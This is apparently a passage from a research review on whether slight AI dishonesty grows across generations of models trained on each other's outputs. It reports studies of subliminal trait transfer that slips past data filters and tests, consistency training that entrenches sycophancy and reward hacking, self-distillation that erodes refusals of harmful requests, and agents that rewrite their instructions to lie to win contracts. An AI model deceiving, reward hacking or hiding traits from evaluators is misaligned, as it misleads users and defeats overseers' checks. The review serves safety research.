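Part of the disagreement is about what counts as growth. GPT-2's share of right-leaning articles rose by about 14 points from generation 0 to its peak. Roe and colleagues would have classified a rise of that size in a trait score as maintenance. The two scales differ, since one is a share of articles and the other is an average of scores, but the results are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

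Keeping the weights from one generation to the next is neither sufficient nor necessary for a trait to grow. Roe and colleagues found no growth when they continued the weights under plain imitation of documents, and the gender gap widened in chains that restarted. Continued weights may still have contributed to the growth in GPT-2, which kept its weights while most of the planted-trait chains did not.

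The origin of the bias is a more likely explanation. GPT-2's slant and the Qwen model's gender associations came from pretraining, so every round began with a model already disposed to them. The original models showed little of the planted traits, scoring only about 2 to 5 out of 100 for hopelessness, and each restart pulled the chain back towards that level. The theorem from Ren and colleagues that repeated learning strengthens what the learner's prior favours also supports this explanation. Hopelessness doesn't fit it, however, because it grew again more often than any other trait even though the original models showed almost none of it.

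The way GPT-2 wrote its training data probably contributed as well. In the main experiment it always chose the most probable next word, which turns a slight preference for a word into a fixed habit wherever that word is the most likely. It also trained on each dataset five times, and in the experiments by Sumit and colleagues even a second pass narrowed a model's answers. Always choosing the most probable word can't be the whole explanation, because the slant also grew when GPT-2 chose at random from the more likely words, and the gender-bias chains sampled at random too.

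The models' size and age may matter, but these studies can't isolate their effects. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the Qwen model in the gender study has half a billion parameters. Nobody has yet compared how a planted trait and a model's own bias change when both start in the same model and pass through the same chain.

### How far this applies to slight dishonesty

None of these experiments measured lying. The judge that scored sycophancy and misalignment did not check what the models believed, and GPT-2's slant has no clear relation to belief.

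The tests were also too coarse to detect a slight bias. If a fully misleading answer scored 100 and an honest one scored 1, a rise in the dishonesty rate from 1% to 5% would add about four points to the average. The 15-point rule would classify this fivefold increase as no change. With one answer to each of 12 questions, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers would be absent from 89% of tests. The finding that traits mostly persist or decay is therefore compatible with a gain well above 1 at low rates.

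A slight bias would be safer than the strong seeds if traits die out below some threshold. It might not be under the Bayesian account, in which a chain moves towards the original model's own level from either side. The planted traits usually began far above that level, so they would be expected to fall rather than grow. A seed with 1% dishonesty could begin below it, particularly on questions that create an incentive to lie. The biases that models already had are closer to that situation, and they grew.

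## Experiments in which the training data shows no trace of the trait

In the chains described so far, each model trained on text that displayed the trait, so removing that text would have stopped the trait from spreading. But *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) showed that a model can pick up another model's preferences by training only on lists of numbers. A filter that catches every misleading report might therefore still let some of the tendency to mislead through.

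### A liking for owls, passed on in numbers

In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues created a "teacher" by instructing a copy of a model to love owls. They put this instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation. The teacher then continued lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. The researchers discarded every answer that broke a strict numbers-only format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than the original model did. The same thing happened with other animals and with trees.

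Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, students of misaligned teachers gave more unethical and dangerous answers even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the training data. In another test, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only the correct and harmless-looking solutions, but the student trained on them still became misaligned.

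The effect can be very large. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduced the animal result and then tested preferences for politicians. A Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers when trained on ordinary number lists, and in about 78% when trained on lists from a teacher that preferred Trump.

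Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that the filters might have missed some meaningful references to the trait. The evidence is mostly against this. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the number lists of a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary lists, it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

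### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Scientific American compares a neural network to pushpins joined by strings. Pulling one string of the student towards its position in the teacher drags other parts of the student the same way. The mathematical version is short. Let θ₀ be the original model's weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's, where Δ is small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each weight affects the output. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs changes its weights by

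δ = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

Δ · δ = η |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative, because it is a squared length times a positive number. The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. This is a simplified form of the theorem that Cloud and colleagues prove. They also trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits by having it imitate a teacher, without using any images of digits or any of the teacher's scores for digits.

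The theorem guarantees the direction of the student's change but not its size. If the inputs barely involve the weights behind a trait, the student picks up almost none of it. The theorem also requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, and the experiments fit this. Number lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

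Later work found that this requirement is a matter of degree. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested thousands of teacher-student pairs of small Pythia models. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any comparison student, and the typical rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% did, and the typical rise was 0.8 points.

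Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction such as "You love cats" works much like adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar pattern. When they removed the pattern from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. This also explains why some traits don't transfer. For four of the animals they tested, adding the pattern directly didn't change the model's preferences, and the students of those teachers didn't pick up the preference either. Misalignment seems to have such a pattern, since strengthening the internal activity linked to toxic characters was enough to make GPT-4o misaligned.

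A small part of the data passes on the trait. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, compared teachers with different preferences and found that they would write different next tokens at only roughly 5% to 18% of positions. Training on those positions alone passed the preference on, while training on all the others passed on little or nothing. A teacher may not be necessary. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' favourite animals by training them on random numbers and leaving selected numbers out of the training signal. The numbers that worked best differed between models.

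### Ten generations of filtered numbers

These experiments all stop after one generation, but Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran ten in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to have a preference for owls, using 90 short examples for each. Each of these teachers then continued 30,000 lists of numbers, and a filter kept only the answers made up of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of Qwen trained on those answers, then wrote lists to train the next fresh copy, and so on, which makes these fresh-start chains. No model after the teachers trained on the word "owl".

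In each generation, the researchers asked 20 questions that called for choosing an animal, took three answers to each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. All of the teachers' answers mentioned owls. Across the three chains combined, the share fell to 55.6% in generation 1 and 21.1% in generation 10. The original Qwen model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers.

The large first drop coincides with the switch from training on owl text to training on numbers. After that, the decline from 55.6% to 21.1% takes nine steps, so the average gain is

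(0.211 / 0.556)^(1/9) ≈ 0.90.

A loss of about 10% per generation halves the trait every six or seven generations. But the loss averaged 14% per generation up to generation 5 and 7% after that, which lengthens the halving time from under five generations to nearly ten.

The simplest Bayesian model predicts that the owl rate falls by the same proportion each generation, because the original model's own rate is close to zero. One possible reason for the slowdown is that number lists transmit some parts of the teacher's shift better than others. If half of the shift kept 99% of its size in each generation and the other half kept 60%, the total would drop to about 80% after one generation and 46% after ten, and by then it would be falling by only 1% per generation. Vo and colleagues can't tell whether the owl rate is heading for zero or for some stable level, because with 60 answers per model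 the rates are too noisy. A curve that levels off at 23% fits their data slightly better than one that falls to zero.

The researchers picked the first of the three chains in advance and the other two because an unusually large share of their teachers' answers passed the filter. That share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across eight teachers that differed only in their random seed and all mentioned owls in every test answer. In a fourth chain, the teacher kept writing words when asked for numbers, only 444 of its answers passed the filter, and the trait wasn't passed on. Having so little data was probably a large part of the reason. When Vo and colleagues cut a successful teacher's data to 444 answers, its students' owl rate fell from 37% to 4% on an earlier set of questions. The way the chains were selected therefore matters a good deal for whether a trait gets started. It seems to matter less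 for the later decline, since the chain picked in advance ended at 20%, between the other two.

Vo and colleagues also used low-rank training (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. A higher rank means more added parameters. Developers often use this method because it is cheap, but the large labs also train all of a model's weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that hidden transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights.

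This objection is now much weaker. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *subliminal learning happens at every rank*, points out that the earlier comparisons used the same learning rate for every rank. With the rate tuned separately, 10,000 examples were enough for the trait to transfer at low ranks, and 250,000 were enough at every rank tested. Full training reached similar transfer only as the data grew towards a million examples, and repeating a small set many times worked poorly compared with adding new examples. Tang and colleagues also got transfer under full training, in a much smaller model. Full training therefore seems to need more data from the teacher, which a large developer could supply without much difficulty.

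### Traits that tests no longer find

Every student in the ten-generation chains was trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which says that the model is Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. Vo and colleagues repeated their tests with an empty system prompt. The table shows the share of answers across all three chains that mentioned owls.

| Model | Default system prompt | Empty system prompt |
|---|---|---|
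| Teachers | 100% | 80% |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% | 0% |

The teachers lost little of the trait when the prompt changed, but their students lost almost all of it, even in the first generation. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in 3 of 180 answers.

The trait was still detectable in the students' internal activity. For each chain, the researchers calculated the average difference in internal activity between the teachers of the other two chains and the original model when answering questions about animals. They then measured how far each student had shifted in the direction of that difference. Under the default prompt, the students in generation 10 still showed about 57% of their teachers' shift. When both were given the empty prompt, the students showed 26% to 29% of their teachers' shift, and the students'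 shift was positive on all 20 questions in every chain, although none of the answers mentioned an owl.

A positive reading is weak evidence by itself. Under the default prompt, the fourth chain gave positive readings at 15% to 18% of its teacher's, even though the trait never passed in that chain, and the transmitting students gave positive readings on a decoy direction unrelated to owls. Under the empty prompt, however, the fourth chain's reading was nearly zero.

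The better evidence comes from an intervention. Vo and colleagues took the difference in internal activity between a generation-10 student and the original model, and added it to the original model's activity with an empty system prompt. The original model then mentioned owls in 19% of its answers. It never mentioned them when the difference came from the fourth chain's student or from a model in a chain that had never had the trait. The added difference was nearly as large as the model's normal activity at that point in the network, so the experiment shows that the student's changes can produce the trait, but not that they would do so in ordinary use.

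Nief and colleagues had already found the same dependence on the system prompt, and they traced it to particular words. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the default prompt and 13% with no prompt. Before training, the figure was 9%. For cats and eagles, switching off the trained parameters only where the model was processing its own name, "Qwen", removed most of the effect.

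A result of zero therefore applies only to the conditions of the test. A developer who tested the generation-10 students without a system prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone, while users who got the default prompt would have seen it in one answer out of five. A test could miss slight dishonesty in the same way, much as some misalignment appeared only on prompts in a code-like format. Dishonesty rates along a chain are comparable only if every model gets the same questions and system prompts, and one of those system prompts should be the one used in training.

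Two other findings suggest that tests can miss what a student model has learned. In the LessWrong experiments, the probability a model gave to the word "cat" rose steadily from the start of training, but the model almost never wrote the word for the first thousand steps because the sampling method excluded unlikely words. A student may also pick up a trait close to the teacher's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured 30 possible answers for each teacher and found that in 75% of cases some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a preference for emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". Similarly, a test that looked only for overstated results might miss that a student had become more flattering.

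Looking inside the model could help, but Vo and colleagues' probe requires the original teachers and knowledge of the trait. Newer methods need less information. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify such traits from the change in the student's weights alone. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports finding single-word traits without knowing them beforehand, but dishonesty has no single word to look for.

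An internal trace that never affects what a model says would still matter if the model could pass it on, though it is not a dishonest bias as defined here. Nobody has tested whether a model can do this, because all the students in these chains wrote their numbers under the default prompt, where they still expressed the trait.

### How easily the transfer breaks

Hidden transfer depends on conditions that real training pipelines often lack. Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the prompts for the number lists mostly suppressed it, even though the biased teacher still wrote the answers. Mixing lists from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher usually suppressed it too, although both teachers had the same preference. Commercial training data comes from many prompts and often from several models, so it is probably closer to these mixtures than to 10,000 lists from a single teacher.

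The effect also varies, and nobody can yet explain why. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, a French model similar in size to the Qwen model. Some preferences moved the wrong way, with students naming elephants, dogs or tigers less often when their teachers preferred those animals. Preferences passed less well through chess moves than through numbers. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a preference for whales passed almost completely through text summaries, but a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

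Still, most of these results come from number lists, and ordinary text may pass traits on more easily. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered natural-language text, which can contain faint hints of meaning that numbers can't. They also tested an increasingly common form of training in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Preferences passed with less training than through number lists, and a few hundred distinct texts gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Part of this transfer wasn't hidden, because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. When the researchers excluded them, the transfer dropped sharply but didn't disappear.

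### From owls to dishonesty

Traits closer to dishonesty can also pass through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained only on numbers from a teacher inclined to cheat tried to hack the games they were playing in 58% of episodes. The original model did so in 11%, and students of neutral teachers in at most 7%. One student in the same study picked up a conditional habit, answering in French on 23.5% of prompts containing certain female names and never on prompts with male names or no names. A tendency to mislead only about failed experiments might pass in the same way.

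Transfer can also be small. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* examines a bias towards one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The bias transferred in seven of eight models, but the shifts ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10.

No experiment has started with a teacher that showed its trait only 1% of the time. If a 1% dishonesty rate shrank in the same proportions as the liking for owls, hidden transfer alone would leave about 0.56% after one generation and 0.21% after ten. A perfect filter on misleading text would then lower the gain, but not to zero. These proportions may not hold for a weaker trait. In the one-step formula, the student's change is proportional to the teacher's, so a teacher that differs only slightly from the original model would change the student only slightly, and chance differences between training runs could easily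 be larger than that change.

The need for closely matched models further limits this route. Models usually match if a developer makes them from the same pretrained model, but mostly not if it pretrains each one from scratch. These experiments also leave out dishonesty inherited directly from the original model. If that model is slightly dishonest, every fresh copy starts out that way, whatever data it is then trained on.

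## Experiments in which models choose or shape their own training data

In most of the chains described so far, the successor trained on everything its predecessor wrote that passed a check on format or quality. Developers often select more strictly, having a model write several answers to each prompt, scoring them and training only on those that score highest. The scorer may be another model or the same one. Some methods also let a model revise its answers or rewrite its own instructions. If any of these steps slightly favours misleading answers, it will favour them again in every generation.

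### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a grader keeps dishonest answers 1.2 times as often as honest ones, and each successor model exactly reproduces the mix it trains on. The odds of dishonesty (the number of dishonest answers for each honest one) then grow 1.2-fold each generation. A dishonesty rate of 1% becomes about 6% after ten generations, 49% after 25 and 94% after 40. The rate grows by a factor close to 1.2 per generation while dishonesty is rare, and by a smaller factor later, because fewer honest answers are left to displace. If the grader keeps dishonest answers 0.8 times as often as honest ones, the rate falls from 1% to about 0.1% in ten generations.

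A grader with a factor of 1.2 would look almost fair. If it compares two answers at a time, it picks the dishonest one in 60% of the pairs that contain one honest and one dishonest answer, and only about 2% of pairs are like that at the start.

The same preference has a larger effect when the grader has more answers to choose from. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derived the general rule with image generators in mind. Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each prompt, users enlarge their favourite, and a public dataset collects the enlarged pictures. When a grader picks one of K answers, retraining multiplies the share of each kind of answer by a factor that depends on how much the grader likes it. For a kind that is still rare, the factor is

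K × a / (a + K − 1),

where a is the strength of the preference. A 60% preference in pairs corresponds to a = 1.5.

| Answers to choose from | Factor per generation | Dishonesty after ten generations, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 6% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 15% |
| 16 | 1.45 | 30% |
| Very many | 1.50 | 37% |

Ferbach and colleagues also show that, with very many candidates, t rounds of selection have the same effect as one round of standard preference training with a penalty of 1/t for departing from the original model. Each additional round therefore lets the model depart further from the original, much as it did when Roe and colleagues repeated preference training, starting each round from the previous round's weights.

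Human-written data slow this growth and can stop it. Suppose the human-written part of each training set is 1% dishonest and the grader's factor is again 1.2. If half of the data are human-written, the dishonesty rate settles at about 1.2%. If a fifth are, it settles at about 4%. If only a tenth are, it settles at about 41%, although it reaches only 3.5% after ten generations. When less than a sixth of the data are human-written, selection multiplies a rare habit faster than the human-written data dilute it.

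Users' tastes can also change with what models give them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that without real data, an output with a large enough lead takes over completely, while a large enough share of real data brings every chain of models to the same end state. A takeover under the paper's conditions requires the output to make up more than three quarters of what the model produces. The theorem therefore describes how an established habit becomes permanent, whereas slight dishonesty starts out rare. If users do come to like what they see most often, people who use a mostly honest model might start to prefer honest answers, which would work against a rare bias.

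### Whether higher scores go with more dishonesty

Whether misalignment grows or fades in these experiments depends on the grader. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) proves that the common practice of keeping the top-scored of several answers raises the rate of misalignment if misaligned answers become more frequent as the score rises, and lowers it if they become less frequent. Both effects get stronger with more candidates, because the best of many answers tends to score higher than the best of a few.

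For example, suppose 1% of a model's answers are misleading, and all of them score in the top half, where they make up 2% of answers. The higher-scored of two answers comes from the top half three times in four, so 1.5% of the selected answers are misleading. Selecting the highest-scored of four raises this to 1.9%. If all the misleading answers score in the bottom half instead, selection lowers the rate to 0.5% with two candidates and about 0.1% with four.

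A developer can check this before training by scoring a batch of answers and comparing the misalignment rates of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. For a bias of 1%, the batch would have to be large, since 1,000 answers contain only about ten misleading ones.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how selection affects false claims that are rare to begin with. They had a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about 8 billion parameters, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. They based each message on a real product description, candidate biography or news story, and instructed the models to stay truthful. Simulated audience members chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the winners. In a second variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false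 or misleading content.

| Model and task | Before | Trained on winning messages | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

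The gains run from 0.7 to 2.9, and ten of the twelve are above 1. Several of the differences are too small to rely on individually. The test used 1,024 products, so Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to about 15, which could easily be chance. Its misleading social media posts rose from about 17 to more than 40, which is unlikely to be chance.

It is less clear that selection caused the increases. In sales, training on winning pitches raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation by 57% but barely changed its success against the original model. Llama's success improved much more, to about 56% of comparisons, while its misrepresentation rose by only 6%. If false claims had been winning over the audience, the model that improved more should have learned to make more of them. Some of the change may come from fine-tuning a model on its own messages. Separating that effect from the effect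 of selection would require a comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, then tested consistency training, a family of methods that train a model to give similar answers when someone samples it repeatedly, rewords the question or asks for a different format. These methods are popular because they need no human-written answers.

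The researchers first fine-tuned open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters to have one of four flaws, which gave them 108 deliberately flawed models:

- *emergent misalignment*, produced with risky financial advice;
- *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a test, for example by writing a program that only works on the test cases;
- *sycophancy*, measured by whether the model confirmed a user's wrong answer to a sum;
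- *reliance on a false clue*, where the model treated any restaurant review that mentioned ambiance as positive.

The researchers then applied seven methods. Five of them produce new training examples, on which the researchers fine-tuned the flawed model again. One picks the answer in which the model is most confident, another has a separate model choose among answers generated in different ways, a third keeps only answers that stay consistent in another format, a fourth has the model revise its draft, and a fifth has it score its own answer. The other two methods train a model directly to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue in the prompt.

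Africa and Mani report 602 runs, but their counts for the four flaws add up to 682. Some of their figures for individual methods also differ between parts of the paper, so the totals for each flaw are the safest to rely on.

| Flaw | Runs | Runs in which the flaw became weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% |
| Reliance on a false clue | 173 | 50% |
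| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

Sycophancy, the flaw closest to dishonesty, was the only one that usually grew. In the five methods that produce new training examples, its rate rose by about 4 percentage points on average, from about 78%. The rate grew by a factor of only 1.05, but it had little room to rise, and the odds of a sycophantic answer rose by roughly 30%. The experiment doesn't show whether the odds would rise as fast from a starting rate of 1%.

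The link to dishonesty is also loose here, because a model that confirms a wrong answer may be flattering the user or may be unable to do the sum.

The growth depended heavily on the kind of model. Sycophancy rose by almost 20 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only been through pretraining, but fell by 0.2 points in the version that Meta had already trained to act as an assistant. Africa and Mani conclude that assistant training protects against this effect, which is reassuring because nearly all released chatbots have had it. They warn that some developers apply consistency training before assistant training.

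### How much of the change came from selection

To test whether selection was responsible, the researchers also tried plain self-training, in which the model writes one answer per prompt and trains on all of them. On average, reward hacking fell by 7 points, about as much as with the consistency methods, but sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that choosing and revising answers is what makes sycophancy grow.

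The evidence is weaker than it appears from the averages. Sycophancy weakened in 30% of the plain self-training runs, only slightly more than the 25% in the main experiment. In comparisons on the same models, the difference between the two approaches was statistically significant for only one method. Most methods also used more random sampling than plain self-training did.

The condition the researchers had proved explained little of what happened. The share of misaligned answers was nearly the same at high and low scores, so picking the top-scored answer should have made almost no difference. In a test on reward hacking, training on a single unselected answer often worked as well as training on one chosen from 16. The researchers suspect that the main cause is a general difference between the answers the methods produce and the model's usual output. That would limit how far the arithmetic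 of selection applies to these methods, though it would still apply to graders whose scores favour dishonest answers.

In a further test, a publicly available scoring model trained on preference data picked the best answers, which is much closer to commercial practice. Sycophancy grew in 18 of 20 runs, but by an average of only 1.5 points.

### Stable and brittle behaviour

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens stable behaviour and weakens brittle behaviour. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, so they look much the same in every sample and format. Attempts at reward hacking vary a lot. One answer guesses the test cases and another repeats a question to raise a count, so a method that rewards consistency across answers gives little support to any one attempt.

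The evidence is a comparison of training answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model. The two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This shows that reward hacking varies between models, which is not quite the same as varying within one model.

The results for the largest models are harder to explain. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking grew in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. The researchers suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which makes the cheating stable. That is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and each setting had only one run. If they are right, findings from small models could be misleading about which flaws fade in larger ones.

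Like top-p sampling, a majority vote removes slight dishonesty when it is scattered across prompts but keeps it when it is concentrated on a few. Suppose a developer takes three answers to each prompt and trains on the majority version. If the model gives misleading answers 1% of the time on every prompt, two of the three will almost never be misleading, and the rate drops to about 0.03%. If it gives them 90% of the time on one prompt in 90 and never on the others, the overall rate is again 1%, but the majority is nearly always misleading on those prompts, so the rate rises slightly to 1.08%.

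Researchers disagree about whether deception is stable. Africa and Mani did not test planned deception but expect it to be a coherent, goal-directed flaw, like sycophancy. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found evidence that deception is unstable. Models in that study recommended it less often the longer they reasoned, and minor changes were enough to reverse a deceptive recommendation. The paper suggests that honesty occupies a larger region of a model's possible answers than deception does, so a small change is more likely to move the model out of deception than into it. But the study measured only recommendations, and a habit of overstating weak findings could be as uniform as sycophantic praise.

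Deception may be stable, but Africa and Mani's experiments cover only one round of training. A second round would start from a model whose brittle behaviour had already faded, so the first round's changes may not repeat.

### Repeated self-distillation

As a side effect, consistency training made the flawed models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Their scores on a standard test of such compliance rose in 489 of 494 runs, although the average rose only from almost 0 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found a much larger change of this kind when they repeated a different method many times.

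The method was self-distillation. The extra text in the prompt consisted of short, harmless remarks that did not make the original models less safe. After each small update, the updated model became the teacher for the next one, so this is a continued-weights chain with many very short generations.

The training prompts were 20 harmful requests, which the models at first refused or answered safely. As training went on, the models began to comply, even with harmful requests they had not seen in training. On 440 of these unseen requests, compliance rose from 26% to 94% in Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in a Qwen3 model, both with 14 billion parameters. The higher figures are close to peak values, because the researchers reported results from the stage of training at which the models' answers to a separate set of test questions were most harmful.

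Across six sizes of Qwen3, larger models changed more. The smallest became slightly less compliant, while compliance in the largest, with 32 billion parameters, rose by 64 points. The researchers think this is because larger models respond more strongly to their prompts, so the prompts have more effect on the outputs used for self-distillation. Scores in mathematics and instruction following did not fall, so a developer who tested only abilities would not have noticed the problem.

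Two control experiments show that the repetition is essential. Compliance did not rise when the teacher stayed fixed as the original model, or when the researchers fine-tuned the original model on its first set of safe answers. Random harmless prompts did not raise compliance either, although the researchers found particular harmless prompts that did.

A small formula shows how repetition can turn a slight push into a large one. Let x be the log-odds of some behaviour, let δ be the change that the extra text makes to x, and let c be the fraction of that change that the model absorbs in one update. With a fixed teacher, x can never move further than x₀ + δ. If each updated model becomes the next teacher, the push starts afresh every time:

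xₙ = x₀ + n × c × δ.

The odds of compliance then multiply by the same factor in each round, as they do under selection. If each update raised the odds by 5%, compliance would rise from 26% to 94% in about 78 updates.

The formula explains the fixed-teacher result but not the direction of the drift. The extra text left the original models as safe as before or safer, so δ should have been zero or negative for compliance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesize that the text slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, where most of a model's safety training takes effect, and that repetition enlarges this change until the model no longer opens with a refusal.

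The experiment measured compliance with harmful requests, not lying, and a model that gives dangerous instructions may be entirely truthful. Honesty may also depend less than compliance on a response's opening words, since a report can begin accurately and mislead in its conclusion. Still, the result gives developers less reason to rely on inspecting training answers, because an inspection of the first round would have found nothing harmful to remove. It also fits the Bayesian account of continued-weights chains, since each round here adds its own push on top of plain imitation.

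### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An AI agent can also change its behaviour by rewriting its own instructions, without any change to its weights. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evolving Deception*, using a bidding game that rewards lying. Two agents compete for a client's contract, and each has a private profile listing its true skills, costs and delivery time. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but would charge $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget.

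GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who sees the private profiles and counts false claims. After each session, the agent learns whether it won, reflects on why, and rewrites its instructions for the next one. The table shows the results for agents given no guidance about deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before | After | Sessions with a false claim, before | After |
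|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 84% | 92% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 90% | 96% |

Deception and win rates rose in all six models. The study measures dishonesty more directly than most, because a false claim contradicts information in the agent's own prompt. When Ying and colleagues asked agents to review their own statements, those that evolved without guidance recognised every deception the auditor had found, so the deceptions were probably not accidental.

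The game is a poor test of slight dishonesty, however, because the agents lied in at least 84% of sessions before they had learned anything. That left little room for lying to increase, and the gains were between 1.04 and 1.10. The agents also rewrote their instructions only once. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but showing stability would take many rounds, including some in which honest agents tried to displace deceptive ones.

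The win rates should also be read with caution. The "before" figures come from single-message bids, in which the first bidders won 2% to 10% of contracts and the second bidders won 0% to 4%. The client had to choose one of the two, so these shares should add up to 100%. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from how the researchers counted wins.

Honest guidance did not put the agents at an obvious disadvantage. In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, Ying and colleagues told some agents to win without lying and others to deceive. Gemini won every contract when told to win honestly. The strategies differed more when agents applied them to nine new scenarios, where Qwen won all the contracts with a deceptive strategy and 67% with an honest one. The researchers conclude that deception transfers better because it works in any setting, while an honest bid has to fit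 the client's needs. Nine scenarios are too few to support so broad a conclusion, and the agents told not to lie still made false claims. The auditor counted more than five per session from two of them, compared with fewer than four from agents without guidance.

Rewritten instructions are relevant to chains of models trained on one another's outputs because their effects can be trained into a successor's weights. A developer could train an agent on its own outputs produced under such instructions, or train a new model on the winning bids. Training on winning bids would select for whatever made them win.

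Without competition, models seem more inclined to include honesty in the instructions they write for themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, starting from an empty one, with no opponent and no outside measure of success. Across 54 runs, honesty was among the values that recurred in the prompts of all six models, and it remained in a run that GPT-4o continued for about 100 rewrites. The contrast with the bidding game suggests that the reward for winning matters more than the rewriting, but the two studies used mostly different models and measured different things. Stroganov analysed the wording of the prompts, not how the models behaved under them, and behaviour can differ greatly from instructions. In the bidding game, agents instructed to win without lying still made false claims in about 40% of their turns.

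## What successive released models show

Commercial developers train models at full scale and increasingly use earlier models to do it, so their successive releases are the closest thing to a real chain of models trained on other models' outputs. Honesty has followed no steady trend across these releases. Some updates made models more honest on a given test and others made them less so, and outsiders cannot tell how much of either change came from earlier models' outputs.

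### Honesty figures for consecutive models

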